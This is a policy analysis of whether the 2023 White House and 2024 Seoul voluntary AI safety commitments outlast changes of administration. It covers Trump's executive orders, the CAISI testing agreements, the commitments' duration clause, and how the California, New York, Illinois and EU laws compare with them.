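# Whether Government-Brokered AI Commitments Survive a Change of Administration

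## What did the companies promise, and what part did the governments play?

Government-brokered AI commitments are public promises about safety that AI companies make at a government's prompting, without a statute requiring them to. The two best-known sets are the eight pledges that the Biden White House announced in July 2023 (the 2023 White House commitments) and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (the Seoul commitments). Twenty-six organisations signed at least one set, and ten of them signed both. A company that made such a pledge is a signatory, and a government that solicited, negotiated or announced it is a brokering government.

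All three governments that brokered the commitments have since left office, but most of the companies still operate and now sell models far more capable than any on the market in 2023. Whether the promises still hold depends a good deal on their wording and on what each government did to secure them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

President Joe Biden announced the first round of commitments on 21 July 2023 with the leaders of seven companies present: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple was the last to join, in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

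The full July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has a preamble by the administration and then eight numbered pledges:

1. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. The companies promised to use both their own staff and outside experts, and to look at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias.
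2. Information sharing with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Each company would set up or join a forum for the purpose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days later, as Ee and O’Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.
3. Security for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The companies would limit access to staff whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect insider threats.
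4. Bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from) for AI-made sound and images, plus tools that let people check whether a given company's system made a given file. Text is not covered, and neither are the stock voices of AI assistants.
6. A public report with every significant new model, setting out its capabilities, its limits, the safety tests the company ran and the model's effects on fairness and bias.
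7. Research on the risks AI poses to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Work on AI for large public problems such as cancer detection and climate change, and support for training students and workers.

Some of these pledges are much easier to check than others. It is easy to check whether a company has a bug bounty that covers its AI systems, but there is no clear point at which a company has stopped "advancing privacy", which is part of the seventh pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues had to break the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies, because the original wording didn't specify what would count as enough.

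Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies promised nothing about when to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and nothing explicit about how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. The eight pledges as worded would not stop a company from releasing a model that it had tested and publicly reported to be dangerous.

### Which models the pledges cover

A sentence on scope narrows the list further. As worded in July 2023, it limited any pledge that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", giving GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The model-specific pledges therefore covered nothing already on sale. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, took them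 to apply only to the next generation of models.

The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, the commitments cover almost every flagship model released since then. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, they cover a model only when it outperforms everything its rivals have already released, so a company a month behind the leader has no obligations for its new model. The examples fit the first reading slightly better because they name particular products, but the wording allows both.

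The wording had changed by September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets the threshold at "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The eight new signatories may explain the change. Few of them looked likely to surpass OpenAI or Google, so a firm like Salesforce or Palantir could have signed under the July wording without ever having a model covered. The September wording covers every new flagship, even one far behind the industry's best, but excludes any smaller model that is less capable than the company's own best.

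It is less clear whether the first seven companies moved to the new wording. Neither White House document extends it to the July signatories, and OpenAI's own copy, in *Moving AI governance forward*, has the July version. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the White House as having modified the scope of the commitments, as if one text applied to every company. The 2024 announcement about Apple did not specify a version.

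The scope limit does not apply to the second, seventh and eighth pledges (information sharing, research on societal risks, and work on public problems). These do not mention particular models, so they apply whatever a company builds.

Most of the other, smaller edits in the September text loosen it. Red-teaming and information sharing must now be consistent with privacy law, other regulations and the company's contracts. The list of dangers to test for now applies "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". According to a new sentence in the introduction, companies' responsibilities depend on their place in the development of AI systems.

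The duration clause is the same in both versions. Under it, the companies "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the ...". Neither version has a calendar date or mentions an election or a change of president.

The July fact sheet, preserved in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), omits both the scope sentence and the duration clause. It also states the pledges more broadly: the companies would test their AI systems before release, without qualification, and make sure users know when content is AI-generated, with no exception for text. The September fact sheet is the same in these respects. People who read only the press material therefore saw a wider promise than the detailed text made, with no stated end.

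### Bletchley and Seoul

The British effort began with a request for documents. In September 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. They published them on 27 October. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists policies from seven companies, the same seven as in the first White House round, under nine headings. Six of the headings roughly match White House pledges. The other three were new: monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what to do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. (The press release of the same day, the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, counts only six companies and leaves out Inflection.)

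These policies are weaker than the White House pledges. Each company described its own practices, and there was no common text to sign. The government published a companion paper of suggested practices, but added that these "do not represent government policy that must be enacted". Even so, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) refers to voluntary commitments made at both Bletchley and Seoul, and reports the company's progress on them.

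On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced sixteen signatories to a common text produced at the AI Seoul Summit. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The rest were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea. The landing page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025 that added more organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to twenty.

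The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight paragraphs grouped under three outcomes.

Under the first outcome, companies promise to identify, assess and manage risks. They will assess a model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They will also set thresholds for severe risk, the levels that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how they will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This fills the largest gap in the White House list, which attached no consequence to a bad test result. However, each company sets its own threshold, with input from governments only "as appropriate", so the promise is less strict than it sounds.

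The second outcome is accountability. In a single paragraph, companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the promises above. The third is transparency. Companies will publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and they will explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

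Besides committing to the outcomes, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul text doesn't say how long the commitments last. It allows companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" if they tell the public about the changes and give reasons. The Paris deadline applied only to publishing the framework, and nothing in the text ends the promise to follow it.

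The introduction to the Seoul text also repeats the eight White House items almost phrase for phrase, as "current best practices" that the signatories affirm they will implement. Ten companies are on both lists: the original seven, Cohere, IBM and, from 2025, Nvidia. They made roughly the same eight promises twice, through different governments, while Apple, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability made them once. Only the American version has a clause about when the promises end.

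### Five things a government can do with a pledge

A government that brokers a commitment can play several roles. It can receive the promise, so that the company owes it to the government. It can also draft the wording, announce the promise, monitor whether the company keeps it, or witness a promise the company makes to someone else, such as the public. The role matters after an election because the recipient of a promise can ordinarily release the company from it, while a witness or announcer ordinarily can't.

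The US government announced the companies' pledges in 2023. Biden presented them himself, and OpenAI introduced its own copy as a list the White House had published first.

The White House also helped draft the commitments, though the record doesn't show who wrote what. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) quotes the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, speaking in June 2023 of "commitments that we're working on right now". OpenAI said the White House coordinated the process. The administration also consulted twenty other countries about the commitments, including the UK and South Korea.

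It is harder to say whether the White House was the recipient of the commitments. Its own language often suggests that it was. In the July fact sheet, the White House described the administration as securing commitments "from these companies", and a year later it wrote of commitments that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had "received". Wang and colleagues also treat them as commitments to the White House. But the pledges name no recipient. They are listed as commitments "that companies are making", and the preamble describes a duty that the companies owe to the public. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden spoke of the industry's "fundamental obligation to Americans". On that view, the president was closer to a witness than a recipient. The text of the pledges should probably count for more than the press material.

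The White House did little visible monitoring of the pledges. Zients promised to enforce them with "every lever that we have in the federal government", in an NPR interview carried in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). The fact sheet has a milder promise, to "remind these companies of their responsibilities". Neither promise came with a procedure. The Associated Press reported the same day, in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), that the commitments gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues called the lack of a monitoring mechanism a key design flaw.

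At Bletchley, the British government made a request of the companies and published links to their responses. It did more at Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* describes the UK and South Korea as securing the commitments from the companies, which again presents the governments as recipients. In the same release, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, said the companies had established the commitments in collaboration with the two governments, which makes the governments look more like co-drafters. The text of the commitments opens with the two governments announcing who has agreed. Like the White House pledges, it does not name anyone to whom the companies owe performance.

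The Seoul text gives governments a continuing role, but mostly not the two that brokered it. Companies are to take input on thresholds from their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered, and to share with them, as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. Nine of the original sixteen companies are headquartered in the United States, and two, Naver and Samsung, in South Korea. None is headquartered in the UK, although Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is in London. The election of a new British government therefore changed no original signatory's home government, while the change in Washington affected more than half of them.

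### What "voluntary" means, and three ways a pledge can fail

A company's promise is "voluntary" if no law required the company to make it, and "non-binding" if no court will enforce the promise itself. People use the two words interchangeably, but an ordinary contract is both voluntary and binding. Neither word means that a company can drop a pledge without breaking its word.

A company that breaks a non-binding pledge may still face legal consequences. Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement terms in the White House announcement, but warned that a company that failed to keep its public pledges could face action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, and the agency has applied it before to companies that broke public promises. Such a case would be about misleading consumers,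 so it would not depend on whether the White House still cared about the pledge.

The governments expected firmer measures to follow. The White House called the July pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September it called them a bridge to government action. In the British press release on Seoul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures.

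When that law is slow to come or the government changes, a pledge can lapse, be superseded or be disowned. It lapses if it ends by its own terms, through the passage of time or through disuse, and nothing replaces it. It is superseded if a later law or pledge replaces it. It is disowned if the brokering government repudiates it or abandons it as policy. Lapsing and being superseded both end the pledge, but when the government disowns a pledge, the company's promise may or may not survive. For example, a new president could call the 2023 commitments a mistake, and a signatory could still publish the model report it promised under the sixth pledge.

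### The changes of government

- 5 July 2024, United Kingdom: Keir Starmer of the Labour Party replaced the Conservative Rishi Sunak as prime minister after the general election of the day before, about six weeks after the Seoul summit.
- 20 January 2025, United States: Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden, three weeks before the Paris summit.
- 4 June 2025, South Korea: Lee Jae-myung took office after a snap election. Yoon Suk Yeol, who had co-chaired the Seoul summit with Sunak, had lost the presidency through impeachment in April.
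- 2026, United Kingdom: Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister, and was in office by the end of November.

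## What did the new US administration revoke in January 2025, and did it reach the company pledges?

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main AI order. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which started a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. Neither of Trump's orders mentions the 2023 White House commitments or has wording that could end them.

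### The revocation of 20 January

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it. Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, and most of its instructions were for federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether a model's output could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

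The first fifteen companies made their pledges before Biden issued the order. He referred to the pledges in section 11, where he told the Secretary of State to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments "similar to those that United States companies have made". That passage presents the pledges as an existing model for other countries to copy, and the order does not require the companies to keep them.

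The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes 78 of Biden's actions, and the AI order is 59th on the list. The reasons Trump gave at the top concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, and AI is mentioned only in the list. Every item is an executive order or a presidential memorandum, and Trump described the list that way in a follow-up order that March, the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The company pledges are neither, so the list does not include them.

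Revoking an order does not by itself cancel the guidance and agreements that agencies produced while it was in force. Trump therefore told the directors of two White House policy councils to review "all Federal Government actions taken pursuant to" the listed orders and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. He also asked for a second list of Biden-era orders, memoranda and proclamations to rescind, due within 45 days. Pledges by companies such as Google and Adobe do not fall into any of these categories.

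### The review under Order 14179

In the introduction to *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump wrote that he was revoking some existing AI policies because they "act as barriers to American AI innovation", but the order doesn't name those policies. Its working parts are narrower, consisting of a 180-day deadline for an AI action plan, a 60-day deadline for revising two budget office memoranda, and the review of actions taken under Order 14110.

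Trump's science, AI and national security advisers review the policies, regulations "and other actions taken pursuant to" Biden's order. They identify any that may get in the way of the new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". The heads of agencies then suspend, revise or rescind "any such agency actions identified".

The original pledges fall outside both steps. Companies made them in July and September 2023, before Biden signed the order at the end of October, so they were not made pursuant to it. Even if the advisers had identified the pledges, the second step gives agency heads power only over agency actions. The Commerce Secretary, for example, can withdraw Commerce's guidance but not Microsoft's promise.

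Apple is a harder case because it signed in July 2024, nine months after Biden's order. Section 12 of Order 14110 set up a White House AI Council whose functions included "industry engagement", so an official who recruited Apple may well have been acting under the order. Any American diplomacy in support of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 may well have been conducted under it too, given Biden's instruction to the Secretary of State. In both cases, though, only the official's action is open to review. Trump could tell officials to stop recruiting companies, but that would not undo Apple's promise.

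The introduction to Order 14179 can fairly be read as covering the collection and follow-up of company pledges, since that work was itself a federal policy. That reading would apply only to the government's side of the arrangement. A president can also drop that side without signing anything, by having the White House stop asking the companies about their progress.

Wang and colleagues agreed, writing that although Biden's order was later rescinded, the companies' voluntary commitments "were not undone". They gave no argument for this, and they scored the companies using only information from before the end of December 2024. Their statement is consistent with the legal texts, but it is not evidence that the companies kept their commitments under Trump.

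### What the administration has said since

The Trump administration appears to have made no official statement ending, renouncing or reaffirming the 2023 pledges by name. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Trump had ordered in January, was an obvious place for one. Its section on removing regulation, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), credits Trump with rescinding an order that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The section's list of documents that agencies should revise or repeal if they hold AI back covers regulations, rules, memoranda, administrative orders, guidance, policy statements and agreements between agencies, but not company pledges.

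Trump came back to the subject in December 2025, in an order published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that he had "revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". This is a harsh verdict on Biden's policy, but it's an odd description of promises that the industry's own leaders went to the White House to announce. (Trump also credited the revocation to Order 14179. He had in fact revoked Biden's order three days before signing it.)

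The administration turned against some of the subjects in the pledges, including bias, discrimination and climate change. In the Action Plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. It also wanted agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". None of this forbids companies from testing their models for discrimination, but signatories that sell to the government may now see a commercial reason to publish less about those tests.

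The plan could also weaken the most likely legal consequence of breaking a pledge, a deception case by the Federal Trade Commission. The administration called for a review of every investigation the commission had opened under Biden, to make sure none advanced "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Deceptive practices are still illegal, but a case looks less likely when the White House is asking the commission to be lenient with the industry.

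The record falls just short of showing that the administration disowned the pledges. The administration dropped the policy that produced them and attacked it in public, but never repudiated the pledges themselves.

### What the pledges lost

The White House pages carrying the commitments came down with the rest of the Biden site, and the National Archives now keeps them. This happens to every outgoing president's website, so the move doesn't indicate hostility to the pledges. But the government that solicited them no longer displays them as its own.

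The officials who had negotiated the pledges and promised to hold companies to them left with Biden. When Trump revoked Order 14110, he removed the legal basis for the AI Council, which had more than two dozen senior members under the deputy chief of staff for policy, and for the instruction to promote similar pledges abroad. There was little else to dismantle, since the Biden White House had never set up a way to monitor the companies.

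Only political pressure remained, and observers expected it to fade. Between the election and the inauguration, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* quoted three policy experts. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought it safe to say that Trump would "not honor the voluntary commitments in full". She expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute expected less pressure on companies to be open about their training data and how they had considered risks such as discrimination. But Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals doubted that companies would stop investing in these areas, even if the pledges disappeared as a formal mechanism.

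Turner Lee's wording is slightly off, because honouring the commitments was the companies' responsibility, not Trump's. But she and Trivedi were right about the loss of pressure in 2025. The administration began paying more attention to AI risk again in 2026, and in June Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government early access to powerful models, mainly on security grounds. This did little for the public disclosure that Trivedi had in mind.

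### Testing agreements with a named counterparty

It is much easier to see what happened to another set of voluntary commitments from the Biden years. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to collaborate with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

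The 2023 pledges on testing and information sharing had not named an agency to do the testing or receive the information. The memoranda named one, so a particular office would know if a company failed to hand over a new model.

The memoranda were also far more exposed to the January 2025 orders than the pledges were. A federal agency had signed them, ten months after Order 14110, and NIST's announcement tied the testing both to that order and to "the voluntary commitments made to the administration by leading AI model developers". That made them very strong candidates for review as agency actions taken pursuant to Biden's order, and Trump's reviewers could have asked the Commerce Department to cancel them all, but the agreements survived. The 2024 announcement also stayed on NIST's website, and its reference to the pledges remained after NIST updated the page on 4 February 2025. NIST more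 likely left the old text alone than meant to endorse it.

The institute also survived, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The tasks listed in the statement depart less from the institute's earlier work. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list adds assessing foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and it does not include bias or discrimination.

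Some outside groups were reassured. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. A month later, Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) put the plan's section on testing frontier models for national security risks first among the parts that he and his colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI welcomed. In January 2026, a House Science Committee (2026) briefing for a hearing still listed the voluntary agreements among CAISI's official tasks.

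### The renegotiation of 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that these were the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

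By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so testers could assess the models' underlying capabilities. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part.

NIST's notice did not include the changed terms or the date of the renegotiation, but the two announcements differ in emphasis. The 2024 announcement covered "AI safety research, testing and evaluation", with safety feedback to the companies and a role for the British institute. The 2026 announcement covered "national security testing", included understanding international AI competition among its aims, and did not mention Britain. Neither announcement mentions any power to delay a release.

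The 2024 agreements lasted because an agency was responsible for them, had staff working on them, and could adapt them to a new president's priorities. The same arrangement let the new administration change what the companies had agreed to. No federal office is responsible for the 2023 pledges, but their text is unchanged, including the parts on bias that the current administration would probably have removed.

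The testing agreements are also much narrower than the 2023 White House commitments. As of May 2026, the announced agreements covered five developers, four of which were among the sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments. The fifth, xAI, never signed them. The agreements deal with government access and testing, and omit watermarks, bug bounties, public model reports and most of the other 2023 promises.

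### CAISI's troubles since spring 2026

An agreement with an agency also depends on the state of the agency, and CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Axios reported that Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was out as director after four days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

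By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

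The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House link was informal, in that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

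Critics of the new reporting line worry that the White House could soften or suppress test results to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and funding. Both could be true. The centre never had much formal independence, since it is part of NIST and a commerce secretary had already rewritten its tasks once. But NIST is a standards agency with more than 120 years of history, while White House staff usually leave with their president. If the testers work for the White House, the agreements will be less likely to survive the next handover than they were in January 2025.

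## When does the 2023 text say the commitments end?

Trump's orders did not end the 2023 White House commitments, so only the commitments' own terms could have. Under the duration clause, the companies "intend" the commitments "to remain in effect" until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...".

In July 2023 the US had no such regulations. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced AI models, the EU has its AI Act, and California also has a law on labelling AI-made content. These laws deal fairly directly with three of the eight commitments, partly with two more, and not at all with the other three. The drafters did not define a few words that determine whether this is enough to end the commitments.

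### "Intend"

The duration clause is the only part of the document that says the companies "intend" something. Elsewhere they "commit", "agree", "pledge" or say what they "will" do. A company's lawyer could argue that "intend" describes the company's plans in 2023, and that a company whose plans later changed has broken no promise about duration.

"Intend" can fairly be read as a forecast, but this helps the company less than it seems to, because the word qualifies only how long the commitments last. On that reading, the pledges have no agreed end, so they don't expire when the company changes its plans.

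In 2023, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that the commitments "will remain in effect" until such regulations are implemented, stating as fact what the text describes as an intention. Wang and colleagues kept the intention but dropped "substantially" from their paraphrase, which makes the condition for ending the commitments harder to meet.

"Until" is also weaker than an expiry date. Once the regulations arrive, a company would be free to drop its pledges, but nothing in the clause would stop it from keeping them.

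### "Regulations"

American lawyers usually distinguish a statute, which a legislature passes, from a regulation, which an agency writes under a statute. The drafters seem to have known the difference, since the White House text describes the commitments as consistent with "existing laws and regulations" one sentence before the duration clause, which mentions only "regulations". Read strictly, the clause would exclude state statutes, though it might include rules written under them. For example, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), as amended in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets a state office adopt "rules and regulations" to carry it out.

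On the strict reading, a European law could end a promise made at the White House, because the EU's AI Act is officially a regulation (number 2024/1689). An act of Congress on the same subject would leave the promise in effect. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted this. In the preamble, they anticipated "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement" and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, so they probably meant binding rules of any kind.

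It is harder to tell whether the clause means only federal rules. The next steps the White House listed were federal, and when it called the pledges a bridge to government action in September 2023, it mentioned an executive order and legislation. But the clause doesn't include the word "federal", and drafters who want that limit can easily write it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a February 2026 bill on liability for AI harms, would stop applying once a federal law or federal regulations imposed overlapping requirements.

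When the White House signed up Apple in July 2024, Biden's executive order already required developers of the most powerful models to report red-team results to the government. Wang and colleagues class that order as a mandatory requirement. The EU had also adopted its AI Act by then. The White House evidently thought that neither had ended the commitments. This is a little evidence of when they end, but it doesn't show what the White House would have accepted as enough to end them.

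### "Substantially the same issues"

Because an "issue" is broader than a duty, a law can cover the issue of model security while requiring less than the companies promised, for example only that they describe their precautions. The clause would be much harder to satisfy if it required the law to be as strict as the pledge.

California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, has a more careful version of the same idea. It lets a developer follow a federal standard in place of the state's rules on reporting safety incidents, but only if the federal standard is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state's Office of Emergency Services decides which federal standards qualify and must withdraw its approval if one stops qualifying. A developer that wants to switch must declare it, and a breach of the federal standard then counts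 as a breach of California law.

New York has nearly the same procedure. Illinois goes further: the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a federal substitute to include independent audits. The duration clause has no such procedure. It depends on whether regulations cover the same subjects, rather than whether they set equivalent standards, and it doesn't assign anyone to decide.

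The clause is also unclear about whether to judge the eight pledges together or one at a time. Its grammar favours judging them together, since "these voluntary commitments" remain in effect as a group. So does the word "substantially", because a law could substantially cover the group while leaving out one pledge. But the pledges are numbered separately and deal with quite different subjects, so a new law on watermarks would not be a reason to close a bug bounty.

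### "Come into force"

A law may not start to bind companies until long after it passes. The official notes to the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the state's labelling law, give an "effective" date of 1 January 2025 and an "operative" date a year later. Legislators then moved the operative date to 2 August 2026. A pledge that lasts until the law comes into force could therefore end 19 months later if the operative date counts rather than the effective date.

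The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) applied only from 2 August 2025. Read literally, the 2023 text could mean that the commitments ended on the first date, within a week of Apple's joining them. The second date makes more sense, because the law doesn't replace the commitments until companies must comply with it.

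By that test, the New York and Illinois laws have not yet ended the commitments. New York legislators passed the first version of their law in 2025 and amended it in 2026. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its requirements for a safety framework and an annual outside audit start a year later. During 2027, large developers in Illinois must therefore publish summaries of risk assessments done under a safety framework, although the state won't require the framework itself until 2028.

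### What the clause leaves out

The clause mentions no date or change of president, and it has no procedure for withdrawing. A company that wants to leave has nobody to notify, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a silent company has left or is still keeping its promises. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

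There is no one to decide whether the condition has been met, so a company can reach its own conclusion and keep it private. A later voluntary pledge, such as the Joint Commitment that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, does not meet the condition because it is not a regulation, though it may have other effects.

### The eight commitments and the new laws

The three state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template", so their columns in the table below are nearly identical. "Covered" means the law gives companies a duty that addresses the pledge's main subject. "Partly covered" means the law leaves out a large part of what the companies promised. For the EU, the comparison is mainly with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk",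 which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

| 2023 commitment | California SB 53 (since January 2026) | New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | EU AI Act (model duties since August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Partly covered: §22757.12(a)(2), (5) | Partly covered: §1421(1)(b), (e) | Partly covered: §10(a)(2), (5), from 2028 | Covered: Art. 55(1)(a) |
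| 2. Information sharing | Partly covered: §22757.12(d), §22757.13(c) | Partly covered: §1422(2)–(3) | Partly covered: §10(e), §15(c) | Partly covered: Art. 55(1)(c) |
| 3. Security of model weights | Covered: §22757.12(a)(7) | Covered: §1421(1)(g) | Covered: §10(a)(7), from 2028 | Covered: Art. 55(1)(d) |
| 4. Bounties for finding flaws | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 5. Labelling AI-made content | Not covered by SB 53; covered by the AI Transparency Act, §§22757.2–22757.3 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered by Arts. 53 and 55; covered by Art. 50(2) |
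| 6. Public model reports | Partly covered: §22757.12(c) | Partly covered: §1421(3) | Partly covered: §10(c) | Partly covered: Art. 53(1)(a)–(b) |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 8. Work on public problems | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The state laws match the pledge most closely on the security of model weights. Both cover unreleased weights and threats from insiders and outsiders. The laws set no minimum level of security, but a large developer must publish its approach and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California.

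The three states' requirements match the red-teaming commitment less closely. A company's framework must describe how it assesses "catastrophic risk" and uses outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk covers only certain dangers that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't include bias and discrimination, which the companies had promised to test for. The EU requires adversarial testing outright, though Article 55 doesn't expressly require the company to use outside evaluators.

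The rules on public reports have a similar gap. California's report must list a model's intended uses and any restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The report need not discuss fairness or the tasks the model does badly. The EU documentation covers capabilities and limitations, but it goes to regulators and businesses that build on the model, not to the public.

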